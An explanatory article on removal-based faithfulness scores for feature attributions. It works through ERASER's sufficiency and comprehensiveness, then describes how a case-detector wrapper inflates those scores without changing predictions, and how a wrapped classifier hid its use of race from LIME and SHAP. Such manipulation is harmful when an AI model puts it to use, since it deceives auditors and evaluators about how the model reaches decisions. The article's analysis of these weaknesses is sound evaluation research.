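# How faithfulness scores for feature attributions can be inflated without changing a model's predictions or explanations

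## What removal-based faithfulness scores measure and how to compute one

A feature attribution is an explanation of a single prediction by a machine-learning model. It either gives each input feature (such as a word in a review or a pixel in a photograph) a number for how much it mattered, or picks out a subset of features as the ones that mattered. Many papers call attributions saliency explanations, and call a selected subset a rationale. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for producing attributions, and these methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, where the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

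Anyone who relies on an attribution therefore needs to check whether it describes the model correctly. The usual automatic test removes either the highlighted features or everything else from the input and records how the model's confidence changes. The result is a faithfulness score. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart’s Law Applies to NLP’s Explanation Benchmarks*, raised such scores severalfold without changing the model's predictions or explanations on ordinary text. The details of how the scores are calculated made this possible.

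### Attribution methods and faithfulness

Experiments on these scores often use three attribution methods. Many language models weight the tokens of a text (words or pieces of words) when they combine them, and the first method takes these attention weights as measures of importance. Integrated Gradients starts at an uninformative reference input, such as a black image, and moves in small steps towards the real one. It averages the gradient of the output with respect to each feature over those steps and multiplies that average by the feature's total change. LIME runs the model on many perturbed copies of the input, fits a simple model to the outputs, and uses the simple model's weights as the attribution.

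Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. An explanation can easily be plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct outputs, but the highlights would not explain how the model reached them. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind for a judge reading a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

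Asking people whether an explanation is faithful doesn't help because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who could answer would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Researchers instead use the model's own behaviour as evidence. They erase the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and check whether the prediction suffers. Jacovi and Goldberg describe, without endorsing it, the assumption behind this test, which is that some parts of the input matter more than others and each part contributes independently of the rest. Independence is doubtful even in a phrase as short as "not bad", where "not" changes what "bad" contributes.

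A usable test of faithfulness also matters outside research. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the example of lenders in the United States, who must give a refused applicant the principal reasons for the refusal. The official interpretation of the rule calls for reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". A lender that generates its reasons with an attribution method therefore needs some grounds for thinking the method is faithful.

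### The ERASER benchmark and its two scores

*ERASER* (Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning; DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) introduced a common benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. Earlier papers had used different datasets and measures, which made progress hard to track. ERASER brings together seven English datasets, including film reviews, yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages and reports of medical trials, in which human annotators have marked the snippets that support the correct answer. Some of its measures test plausibility by comparing a model's explanation with those human marks. The others, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, are meant to capture faithfulness. DeYoung and colleagues based both on earlier work and called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

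Write x for the natural input (the unaltered text), e for the part that the explanation selected, and x∖e for everything else. Let p be the model's confidence in the class it predicts for x. Then:

sufficiency = p(e) − p(x)

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x∖e)

Sufficiency compares the explanation-only input with the natural input. If the selected words are enough to produce the prediction, the model should be about as confident on those words alone. Comprehensiveness compares the natural input with the explanation-removed input. If the model relied on the selected words, its confidence should fall when they are removed. A negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident without those words, which is evidence against the explanation.

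With these definitions, higher is better for both scores. ERASER, however, defines sufficiency as p(x) − p(e), so lower is better. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, keep ERASER's sign, as do Shanklin and colleagues. Hsia and colleagues flip it, arguing that sufficiency is a virtue and more of it should mean a larger number. Multiplying by −1 converts between the two conventions. When a paper doesn't state its convention, it can usually be inferred from a random baseline's score. On ERASER's film reviews, for instance, LIME has a printed sufficiency of 0.093 and randomly chosen tokens have 0.330. Since LIME should do better than chance, lower must be better in that table, and in the convention used above the two values are −0.093 and −0.330.

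### Computing the scores

Hsia and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a very short film review: "I like this movie. The acting is great."

1. Run the model on the whole text and note the predicted class and the confidence in it. Here the class is "positive" and the confidence is 0.7.
2. Run the attribution method and rank the tokens by importance.
3. Decide how many tokens count as the explanation. Here it is four words out of eight: "like", "acting", "is" and "great".
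4. Decide how to remove a token, and build the two ablated inputs. With plain deletion, the explanation-only input is "like acting is great." and the explanation-removed input is "I this movie. The".
5. Run the model on both, and record its confidence in "positive". It is 0.8 on the first and 0.4 on the second.
6. Subtract. Sufficiency is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, and comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3.

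The class stays fixed after the first step. With only two classes, if the model's confidence in "positive" falls to 0.4, the model now favours "negative", but the calculation still uses 0.4. The calculation doesn't use the correct label, since a wrong prediction needs explaining as much as a right one. An attribution method's score on a dataset is the mean of its scores on all the test inputs.

Steps 3 and 4 leave choices open, and papers make them differently. Hsia and colleagues keep the top 10% of tokens, which would leave one word of the eight-word review if one rounds up. DeYoung and colleagues propose either selecting as many tokens as human annotators marked on average in that dataset, or repeating the calculation with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaging the results. Hase and colleagues drop the 1% level and average over the other four. For comprehensiveness, they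 remove those shares of the tokens instead of keeping them.

These choices affect the score. Film reviews in ERASER average 774 tokens, so the 1% level covers about eight of them. The sentence pairs in e-SNLI, another of the seven datasets, average 16 tokens. Since 1% of that is less than one token, whether any token is removed at that level depends on the rounding rule. The averaging formula printed in ERASER can also affect the score, because it starts the sum at a zeroth level and divides by six. For comprehensiveness, the zeroth level presumably means that no tokens have been removed, so it adds nothing to the sum. If removal lowered the confidence by exactly 0.3 at each of the five real levels, the formula would then give 0.25, while a plain average would give 0.3. Anyone comparing a new result with an old one should check which average the code computes.

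A faithfulness score is hard to interpret without a baseline, so DeYoung and colleagues also scored random rankings of the tokens, averaged over ten runs. On the film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.129 for attention, 0.142 for simple gradients and 0.187 for LIME, against 0.058 for random rankings. Part of each score therefore comes from deleting words at all, regardless of which ones. The same table shows that plausibility and measured faithfulness can rank methods differently. Attention agreed best with the human annotators on these reviews but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods.

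The rule for removing a feature, chosen in step 4, is called the replacement function. Deleting a token moves every later token forward. One can instead keep the position and insert a special mask token, set the token's internal representation to zero, or leave the text unchanged and hide the token from the model's attention. Pixels can't be deleted from an image, so people replace them with an average colour, black, random values or a blur. Hase and colleagues stress that this rule is part of what the score means, because it determines the input with which one compares the original. A feature is important only relative to some version of the input that lacks it. The rules also differ in how unusual the resulting inputs are for the model.

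A more elaborate rule fills the gap with other tokens and averages over them. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to compute attributions for the prompts of eight language models. For each prompt token, the method compares the probability of the model's response when the token is in place with the average probability when tokens from the whole vocabulary replace it, each weighted by how well it fits the rest of the prompt. The weighting keeps unlikely substitutes from dominating the result, but the method takes far more computation than deletion.

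### Relatives of the two scores

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness belong to a larger family of scores, and the older ones come from work on images. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), Samek and colleagues overwrote image regions one at a time, from most to least relevant, and measured how fast the classifier's score dropped. The average drop is called the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, and ERASER's average over several levels takes its idea and name from it. Samek and colleagues also overwrote regions from least to most relevant and proposed the gap between the two curves as a measure of quality. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced the deletion and insertion curves in *RISE* (2018). The prediction gaps on important and unimportant features, PGI and PGU, come from *OpenXAI* (2022), a toolkit for evaluating explanations.

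| Score | What it removes | What it reads off | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion curve | Pixels, most important first | Area under the confidence curve | Lower |
| Insertion curve | All detail at first, by blurring; then it restores pixels, most important first | Area under the confidence curve | Higher |
| AOPC | Image regions or tokens, most important first | Average drop in confidence over the steps | Higher |
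| PGI | The top-ranked features, by adding noise or deleting words | Size of the change in confidence, in either direction | Higher |
| PGU | All the other features, in the same way | Size of the change in confidence, in either direction | Lower |

The prediction gaps are most similar to comprehensiveness and sufficiency when the input is text. *In-Context Explainers* (2023) adapts the two gaps to sentences by deleting words instead of adding noise. PGI then becomes the absolute value of comprehensiveness, and PGU the absolute value of sufficiency. Dropping the sign can change whether a result counts for or against an explanation. In the film review, the model's confidence rises from 0.7 to 0.8 on the explanation-only input. That rise improves the explanation's sufficiency score, but it also gives a PGU of 0.1, which counts against the explanation because removing unimportant features should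 make no difference.

Even sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, as Shanklin and colleagues prove with a toy model of four features. When the scores are rescaled so that the model's confidence on the full input is 1, an explanation that selects features 2 and 3 has a sufficiency of −0.65 and a comprehensiveness of 0.75, while one that selects features 3 and 4 has −0.70 and 0.95. The first does better on sufficiency and the second on comprehensiveness, although both calculations are correct. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement, and that the rest has to be specified by the explanation's intended use. That seems right for these two scores, at least, because whether the selected features are enough for a prediction is a different question from whether the prediction needs them.

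Recent work still uses removal-based scores. Shanklin and colleagues count both ERASER scores, AOPC, the insertion curve and the two prediction gaps among the prominent measures of faithfulness, and want to help auditors and practitioners choose between such measures when they disagree. For large language models, Shilpika and colleagues describe ERASER's distinction between plausibility and faithfulness as foundational. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, use the removal idea in training. They aim to identify which sentences of a prompt influenced a given part of the response, for models that return only text. They train a stand-in model to rate how well a prompt and a response fit together, and then a small network to select prompt sentences. The network's training objective rewards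 a good fit between the response and the selected sentences, and a poor fit between the response and the remaining sentences. These two terms closely resemble sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

### Why a drop in confidence is ambiguous

The classifier was trained on whole reviews, so the fragment "I this movie. The" is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike its training data. The model's confidence of 0.4 may reflect the loss of the words that made the review positive, which is what comprehensiveness is supposed to detect. But the model might also have lost confidence on any fragment this unusual, whichever words were missing.

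Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, raised this objection to removal tests on images and put numbers to it. Their classifier, a standard network named ResNet-50, labelled 76.68% of test images correctly on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When they overwrote a random 90% of each image, its accuracy collapsed to 0.5%. New networks of the same design, trained on images with the same kind of damage, averaged 63.53%. So the surviving tenth of the pixels still held enough information to classify most of the images, and the greater part of the original network's collapse came from the unfamiliar look of its input. (Their own remedy, retraining after removal, is now a benchmark in its own right, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes it as widely adopted.)

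An explanation-only text at the 10% level has also lost 90% of its tokens. The effect may differ in size, since Hooker and colleagues measured accuracy on photographs, whereas the ERASER scores measure confidence on text. But the concern also applies to language models. Rezaee and colleagues note that masked prompts can shift the distribution of inputs, so they periodically update their stand-in model with new responses to such prompts.

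Hase and colleagues accept the worry but think the argument for it needs correcting. They reply that, for a particular trained model, the cause of a drop is unambiguous, because replacing the features changed that model's output. A network that had seen such inputs in training would be a different network. They are right about the cause, and their reply matters to anyone who wants to explain the model they actually have. But the worry about the scores remains, because the reply doesn't explain where the model's output on an ablated input comes from.

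Their example is a classifier trained to label single words as positive or negative. To score an explanation of one of its predictions, you replace the word with a mask token and record the model's confidence. Every such score depends on the model's output when its only input is the mask token, which never occurred in the training data. That output depends more on the random starting weights and the training settings than on anything the model learned about words. Two training runs could produce models that make the same predictions for every word in the dictionary but have different faithfulness scores.

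## How a score rises while predictions and explanations stay the same

In the single-word example, the model's output for a lone mask token is an accident of training, but someone who controls the model can also choose that output. Hase and colleagues mentioned this possibility without trying it. Hsia and colleagues later replaced a classifier's predictions for texts with missing words, kept its predictions for whole texts the same, and measured how far the two ERASER scores rose.

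### What the algebra allows

Write c for p(x), the model's confidence in its predicted class on the natural input. Since p(e) and p(x∖e) are also confidences, neither can fall below 0 or exceed 1. For a given c, this fixes the range of each score:

sufficiency = p(e) − c, which lies between −c and 1 − c

comprehensiveness = c − p(x∖e), which lies between c − 1 and c

Sufficiency is highest when the model is certain of the predicted class on the explanation-only input, and comprehensiveness is highest when the model's confidence in that class is zero on the explanation-removed input. The higher the model's confidence c in the predicted class on the natural input, the higher the maximum comprehensiveness and the lower the maximum sufficiency. With |Y| classes, c is at least 1/|Y|, because otherwise some other class would have higher confidence. In a two-class task, c is therefore at least 0.5,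 and sufficiency is at most 0.5.

When one adds the two scores, c cancels:

sufficiency + comprehensiveness = (p(e) − c) + (c − p(x∖e)) = p(e) − p(x∖e)

The sum can't exceed 1, and it doesn't include the model's confidence on the natural input. That input still determines which class the calculation uses and which tokens the explanation can select. Once those are fixed, the sum depends only on the model's confidence on the two ablated inputs, so anyone who can set those two confidences can set the sum.

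In the eight-word film review, sufficiency was 0.1 and comprehensiveness was 0.3, so their sum was 0.4. Suppose someone changes the model so that its confidence in "positive" is 1.0 on the explanation-only input and 0.0 on the explanation-removed input. Sufficiency becomes 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 and comprehensiveness becomes 0.7 − 0.0 = 0.7, the largest values that c = 0.7 allows, so their sum rises to 1.0. The model still predicts "positive" for the full review with a confidence of 0.7, and the explanation is still the same four words.

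Many other faithfulness measures have the same weakness in principle. Shanklin and colleagues write a wide range of them in one form, in which a measure compares the natural input with altered inputs and may use the model only through its outputs on them. A model that gives the right outputs on the altered inputs will do well on any measure of that form, but those outputs are much harder to produce for some measures than for others. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the model only needs to return 1 or 0 for the right class. Explanation infidelity, which Shanklin and colleagues also discuss, uses the attributions to predict how much a given alteration should change the output, and penalises the squared error of that prediction. To get a perfect infidelity score by manipulation, the model would have to infer, from the altered input alone, its confidence on the natural input and the change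 the attributions predict.

### The wrapper

Hsia and colleagues needed a model that answers whole texts normally and ablated texts in whatever way suits the score. They built one by putting a second classifier, the case detector, in front of the original model. The detector sorts each incoming text into a case, and the case determines the output:

| Detected case | What the wrapped model returns | Confidence in "positive" for the film review |
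|---|---|---|
| Natural input | The original model's output | 0.7 |
| Explanation-only input, predicted class y | Confidence 1 in y | 1.0 |
| Explanation-removed input, predicted class y | Confidence 0 in y, and 1 in another class | 0.0 |

The detector chooses among 2|Y| + 1 cases, one for natural inputs and two for each class. With two classes, as for film reviews, there are five cases. The detector has to identify the class as well as the kind of input because the score depends on the model's confidence in the class it predicted for the whole text, and the wrapped model receives each ablated text without that prediction. Lowering its confidence in the wrong class would worsen the score.

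In the toy example, nothing in "I this movie. The" shows that the review was positive, but real reviews are much longer and usually contain plenty of evidence about their class even without their top 10% of tokens. When Hsia and colleagues removed those tokens from the reviews in ERASER's Movies dataset, the original model's average confidence in its predicted class was still 82% with attention as the attribution method, 73% with Integrated Gradients and 61% with LIME. This redundancy keeps comprehensiveness low for an ordinary model, and it also lets the detector identify which class to suppress.

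To train a detector, Hsia and colleagues took every text in a dataset's training set, added its explanation-only and explanation-removed versions, and labelled each with its kind and the model's predicted class. The ablated versions depend on both the model and the attribution method, so each combination of model and method needs its own detector. They trained 20 detectors, one for each combination of five of ERASER's datasets and four attribution methods. The datasets were Movies, BoolQ (the yes/no questions), MultiRC (questions about a passage), FEVER (claims to check against evidence) and Evidence Inference (the medical trials). The methods were attention, Integrated Gradients, LIME and randomly chosen tokens.

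None of this took unusual resources. The original classifiers and the detectors were both versions of the 110-million-parameter language model BERT. Hsia and colleagues trained the classifiers for ten passes over the data and the detectors for three, on four graphics cards.

A detector that made no mistakes would give every text a sufficiency of 1 − c and a comprehensiveness of c, which sum to 1.

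### How far the scores rose

The table gives each score on Movies and BoolQ before and after Hsia and colleagues added the wrapper. The averages also include random explanations.

| Dataset and attribution method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movies, attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | −0.11 → −0.09 | 0.07 → 0.80 |
| Movies, Integrated Gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | −0.08 → −0.09 | 0.18 → 0.74 |
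| Movies, LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | −0.01 → 0.00 | 0.37 → 0.82 |
| Movies, average over four methods | gain of 0.59 | gain of 0.05 | 0.14 → 0.78 |
| BoolQ, attention | 0.05 → 0.59 | −0.01 → 0.16 | 0.04 → 0.75 |
| BoolQ, Integrated Gradients | 0.03 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.25 | 0.04 → 0.98 |
| BoolQ, LIME | 0.09 → 0.73 | 0.08 → 0.26 | 0.16 → 1.00 |
| BoolQ, average over four methods | gain of 0.63 | gain of 0.20 | 0.05 → 0.88 |

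Comprehensiveness rose by at least 0.44 in every row. On BoolQ, the score for Integrated Gradients rose from 0.03 (almost no effect) to 0.73. Anyone who took these scores at face value would conclude that the method's explanations had gone from nearly worthless to excellent.

Sufficiency rose much less, and on Movies it hardly changed. Hsia and colleagues point out that the original model was already very confident on the explanation-only inputs, averaging 89% with attention, 91% with Integrated Gradients and 99% with LIME. Adding a method's original comprehensiveness to the model's confidence on the explanation-removed inputs gives the average c, which is about 0.99 for all three methods on Movies. Average sufficiency therefore couldn't exceed roughly 0.01, and LIME's score of −0.01 was already close to that limit, while comprehensiveness could go as high as 0.99.

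Sufficiency had more room to rise on BoolQ because the model was less confident on natural inputs. Its F1 score, a measure of classification performance that here weights each class equally, was 58.4 on BoolQ, against 92.4 on Movies. With a nearly perfect detector, the wrapped model's comprehensiveness should equal the average c, which suggests a c of about 0.73 on BoolQ and a ceiling of about 0.27 for sufficiency. The wrapped model's sufficiency reached 0.25 with Integrated Gradients and 0.26 with LIME.

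Sufficiency rose by an average of 0.05 on Movies, but nearly all of that gain comes from random explanations. The changes for the three real methods were +0.02, −0.01 and +0.01. The paper prints the same figures for random explanations on Movies as on BoolQ, so at least one of the two rows is probably a copying error. The wrapper raised comprehensiveness in every set-up, but sufficiency fell slightly with Integrated Gradients on Movies and with attention on MultiRC (from −0.16 to −0.18). Hsia and colleagues' description of the wrapper as effective at raising both scores in every set-up is therefore only roughly true of sufficiency.

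Hsia and colleagues attribute the remaining shortfall from a perfect sum to the detectors' mistakes, and simple arithmetic supports this. On BoolQ with attention, the detector was right 91.8% of the time. Each text supplies three inputs, so if the test mixed the three kinds equally, the 8.2% error rate means about 0.25 mistakes per text. Mistakes on natural inputs were rare, so nearly all of these were on ablated inputs, where a mistake about the class usually turns a confidence of 1 into 0 or the reverse and lowers the sum by 1. The sum should then be about 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, which is the value in the table. The same calculation comes within about 0.01 of the printed sum for all six pairs of dataset and method in the table.

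This fit also suggests that most of the detectors' mistakes were about the class rather than the type of input. On Movies, an explanation-only input averages about 77 tokens and an explanation-removed input about 700, so a detector would seldom confuse the two. On BoolQ, the detectors were right 99.3% of the time with Integrated Gradients and 99.8% with LIME, and the sums reached 0.98 and 1.00 respectively.

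### Random explanations that outscore LIME

Randomly chosen tokens should score worse than any attribution method that works at all, so they are the clearest test of whether a high score is evidence of a good explanation. The table gives comprehensiveness scores on the three datasets outside the main results.

| Dataset | LIME, original model | Random, original model | LIME, wrapped model | Random, wrapped model |
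|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| FEVER | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

With the original model, LIME scores higher than random tokens on every dataset, as it should. With the wrapped model, random tokens score between two and ten times as high as LIME did with the original model. Hsia and colleagues call this result alarming because an explanation generated without any interaction with the model can be made to score higher than a real method.

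Wrapping the model also shrinks the gap between the scores for LIME and random tokens, from 0.21 to 0.02 on MultiRC, from 0.05 to zero on FEVER, and from 0.11 to 0.01 on Evidence Inference. Once a detector supplies the confidences, it makes almost no difference which tokens the explanation selected. Checking the random baseline would expose the inflation here, because 0.91 is implausibly high for random tokens. But the check works only if the model's wrapper also covers random explanations. Each detector learns the ablated inputs of one attribution method, and Hsia and colleagues don't report how a detector trained on LIME's explanations treats random ones.

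The result is weaker for sufficiency. On MultiRC, the wrapper raised the sufficiency of random tokens from −0.39 to −0.29, still below LIME's −0.23 with the original model. On Evidence Inference, it raised their score from −0.21 to −0.15, level with LIME, and on FEVER from −0.24 to −0.15, above LIME's −0.23. A likely reason is that a random tenth of a text often contains little evidence about its class, so the detector has to guess which confidence to raise. The class is easier to recover from the other nine tenths because they are almost the whole text.

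### Do the predictions and explanations really stay the same?

Hsia and colleagues claim that the wrapper changes nothing on natural inputs, which is what makes the experiment interesting. They state this without qualification in the abstract of the published paper, but in the body they write that the predictions and explanations are the same "most of the time", because the detectors recognised 99% of natural inputs on average. In their 2023 preprint, they likewise write that the outputs are "typically" the same.

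The effect on the other 1% depends on the mistake. If the detector misclassifies a whole positive review as an explanation-only input of the positive class, the wrapped model still predicts "positive", but its confidence jumps to 1. If the detector misclassifies the review as an explanation-removed input of the positive class, the prediction flips to "negative". The F1 score stayed at 92.4 on Movies and 58.4 on BoolQ. The Movies test set has only 200 reviews, so one changed prediction would move the score by about half a point, and probably none changed. F1 fell from 71.4 to as low as 70.3 on MultiRC, and from 90.7 to as low as 89.2 on FEVER. These losses are small compared with the gains in comprehensiveness, but the wrapper did change some predictions on these two datasets.

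Whether the explanations stay the same depends on how the attribution method uses the model. Random selection doesn't use the model, so the wrapper can't affect it. Attention weights come from a single run on the natural input. As long as the detector recognises that input as natural, the original model processes it as before, and its attention weights don't change.

LIME differs because it queries the model on ablated inputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes how LIME picks the number of words to keep, with every number equally likely, then draws that many words at random from the text and drops the rest. Roughly a tenth of the resulting texts keep at most 10% of the words, and another tenth keep at least 90%. These look much like the inputs that the detector learned to recognise. LIME also gives the most weight to samples with only a few words missing,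 because they are closest to the original text.

If someone ran LIME on the wrapped model, the detector would probably intercept many of its queries. The wrapped model's confidence in "positive" would drop to 0 for most reviews with some words missing, whichever words those were. LIME would fit its simple model to these outputs, so its weights would show little about which words mattered to the original model. Integrated Gradients has a milder version of this problem. The steps between its reference input and the real one aren't natural texts either, and wherever the detector intercepts a step, the output is constant and the gradient is zero.

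In an earlier experiment on tables of data, described in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built a wrapper to change the explanations. (SHAP is similar to LIME but weights its queries according to game theory.) They imagined a company that wants to use a discriminatory classifier and expects a regulator to inspect it with these methods. One of their classifiers used only race to label defendants as likely to reoffend, in a dataset of 6,172 people from Broward County, Florida. The wrapped classifier kept using race for real defendants, but used an invented feature unrelated to race for the perturbed records that LIME and SHAP generate. An ordinary random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) detected which records were perturbed. Slack and colleagues report that neither method then flagged race as important for any defendant in the test set.

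A wrapper can therefore inflate a score and leave LIME's explanations unchanged only if LIME's queries don't trigger the detector. The simplest way to ensure this is to run LIME on the original model and use the wrapped model only for scoring. Hsia and colleagues don't state which model LIME queried, but they seem to have done this, because they needed LIME's explanations to train the detector and so must have computed them before a wrapped model existed. One could also train the detector to treat LIME's random samples as natural inputs. It would then have to distinguish the highest-ranked 10% of words from any other 10%, which might be feasible because LIME's top words tend to be strong evidence for one class.

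If a developer supplies the model, the explanations and the score together, the manipulation works as Hsia and colleagues describe. An auditor who has access only to the wrapped model and runs LIME on it independently would probably get different explanations from the ones the developer published, but would find nothing wrong with attention weights.

The highlighted words can't describe how the wrapped model reaches its prediction on a whole review any more accurately than they did for the original model, because the computation is the same apart from one added check by the detector. A more basic objection is that the wrapped model is a different model and its scores are correct for it. It does lose confidence in "positive" when someone deletes the highlighted words, just as Hase and colleagues were right that replacing features causes the change in a given model's output. But it loses confidence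 because its detector classifies the text as damaged, and the results for random tokens show that this happens whichever words are missing. A full account of this behaviour would have to mention the detector, and none of the attributions does.

### When the ablated inputs look natural

Hsia and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if a classifier can distinguish ablated inputs from natural ones, and that an attribution method might produce ablated inputs that look natural. Their experiments don't include such a case.

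Short texts are one candidate. In ERASER's e-SNLI dataset, which wasn't among the five, the top 10% of a typical text is only one or two words, and removing one adjective from a sentence often leaves a normal sentence. Explanations made of whole sentences would have a similar effect, since a long review still reads like a review without one of its sentences.

The inflation should also depend on how many tokens are removed. Hsia and colleagues tested only the 10% level, while the ERASER procedure can average over levels from 1% to 50%. At the 1% level, an explanation-removed film review has lost only about eight tokens and might easily be mistaken for a natural one. At the 50% level, both ablated inputs contain half of the text, so length doesn't help distinguish them. A detector trained for several levels at once would have a harder task, and the inflation would probably be smaller than in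 the table.

Failed detection does little harm to someone trying to inflate a score. If the detector mistakes an ablated input for a natural one, the original model handles it, and the score for that text is the same as it would have been without the wrapper. Mistakes about the class do more harm, but natural-looking ablated inputs don't obviously make them more common. The larger risk for the manipulator is that a detector faced with such inputs also starts to mistake natural inputs for ablated ones. The wrapped model's predictions would then change, and ordinary accuracy tests would reveal it.

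### Related experiments on images, tables and language models

No one appears to have published a repetition of this experiment on images, tabular data or large language models, though one may exist. Hsia and colleagues leave open whether the same problem exists in computer vision. They also manipulate scores from a separate evaluator model in the same paper, again only on text. Several other experiments have raised faithfulness scores by different means.

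The closest work on images and tables, *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (Yoshikawa and Iwata, 2023), also changes the model, but openly and to make its explanations more faithful. It trains classifiers to do well on the insertion and deletion scores by adding two terms to the usual penalty for wrong predictions. One rewards high confidence when the image contains only its top-ranked pixels, and the other rewards a large drop in confidence when those pixels are missing. Apart from the averaging over many levels, these are the quantities the wrapper manipulates. The classifier itself learns the outputs that the score rewards, so the method uses no detector.

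The extra training was tested on two collections of small photographs and six tabular datasets. On the photographs, the insertion and deletion scores were better than after ordinary fine-tuning, and with suitable settings accuracy was about the same. The scores of 1,000 individual test images were also compared before and after training, using Grad-CAM, a method that computes importance from a network's internal feature maps. Both scores improved for 57.8% of the images with the extra training, against 34.6% with ordinary fine-tuning.

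Yoshikawa and Iwata conclude that the explanations became more faithful. They may be partly right, because the explanations changed too. After the extra training, the heatmaps in their examples put more weight on the object in the picture, so the classifier may have come to rely on that region. But the classifier also learned how to respond to masked images, which alone would raise the scores. As a safeguard, they checked sensitivity-n, a score they hadn't trained for, and it improved as well. But sensitivity-n is also based on the drop in confidence when parts of the image are removed, so it can't distinguish between these two causes. Their result shows that training can raise these scores on images with little loss of accuracy, but not how much of the rise is inflation.

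*SHLIME* (2025) uses the same kind of detector as *Fooling LIME and SHAP* to change the explanations LIME and SHAP produce for tabular data. As Slack and colleagues did, it projects real records and LIME's perturbed copies onto two dimensions and finds that the two groups are clearly distinguishable. This suggests that a case detector could also be used to inflate faithfulness scores on tabular data, at least when the test removes features in a similarly crude way.

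One can also raise a score without changing the model. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong attribution method for images by Poppi and colleagues that outperforms leading methods on existing scores. Fake-CAM changes the explanation, whereas *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) keeps both the model and the explanation fixed and varies only the settings of the test. It finds that an evaluator must choose at least three settings for a typical faithfulness score, and often more. Scores that check whether an explanation falls inside a marked region of the image usually have one setting or none, which makes them harder to manipulate.

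For large language models, the nearest work concerns explanations that the models write themselves. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness* (2025) formally defines when a score for such explanations can be gamed. The score is based on altering the input, then checking whether the alteration affected the prediction and whether the explanation mentions it. It is α-gameable if some model can reach the value α even though its mentions are statistically independent of the effects. One existing score measures how often explanations mention the alterations that affected the prediction. A model that mentions every alteration scores a perfect 1 on any dataset, without distinguishing the important alterations from the rest.

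The definition as written doesn't cover removal-based scores, but the random explanations nearly meet its central condition. The model had no influence on which tokens were chosen, yet the two scores still summed to 0.47 on MultiRC, 0.50 on Evidence Inference and 0.75 on FEVER.

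## Why scores from different models cannot be compared directly

A wrapper inflates a score by changing how a model responds to ablated inputs. Ordinary models also differ in this response, because normal training does little to control it. One model can therefore outscore another without having better explanations, even when no one is trying to deceive. Yet researchers often compare models by their faithfulness scores, for example to argue that a new training method makes a model easier to explain. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) found eleven studies from leading machine-learning venues that make such comparisons.

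### How a model's inner workings limit its score

Edin and colleagues calculate both ERASER scores as an AOPC (an average drop over several steps), removing one feature at a time until none are left. Removing the most important features first gives comprehensiveness, while removing the least important first gives sufficiency once the sign is reversed so that higher is better.

Their first two toy models each take four features with a value of 0 or 1:

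f1 = 0.2x1 + 0.3x2 + 0.1x3 + 0.4x4

f2 = 0.0x1 + 0.1x2 + 0.7x3 + 0.2x4

When all four features are 1, both models output 1.0. Each model only adds up its terms, so its weights are a perfect attribution. For f1, the test removes features 4, 2, 1 and 3 in that order. The total drop after each step is 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, so comprehensiveness is 0.75. For f2, the order is 3, 4, 2, 1 and the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, so comprehensiveness is 0.90. Sufficiency is −0.50 for f1 and −0.35 for f2.

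The second model gets better scores on both measures, although both explanations are perfect. It relies mostly on one feature, so the first removal causes most of the change in its output. Edin and colleagues accept that relying on few features may be a good property, but think it should be measured separately.

The way a model combines its features matters too. Two more toy models, f3 and f4, each award 0.7 for the first pair of features and 0.3 for the second pair. In f3, one feature of a pair is enough to earn the award, while f4 needs both. Edin and colleagues tried every order of removal to find the lowest and highest AOPC that any explanation could reach:

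| Model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| f1, several features matter | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| f2, one feature dominates | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| f3, either feature of a pair is enough | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| f4, both features of a pair are needed | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The worst possible explanation of f4 has a comprehensiveness of 0.65, which is higher than that of the best possible explanation of f3. Anyone who used this score to compare explanations of the two models would always prefer those of f4, however bad they were.

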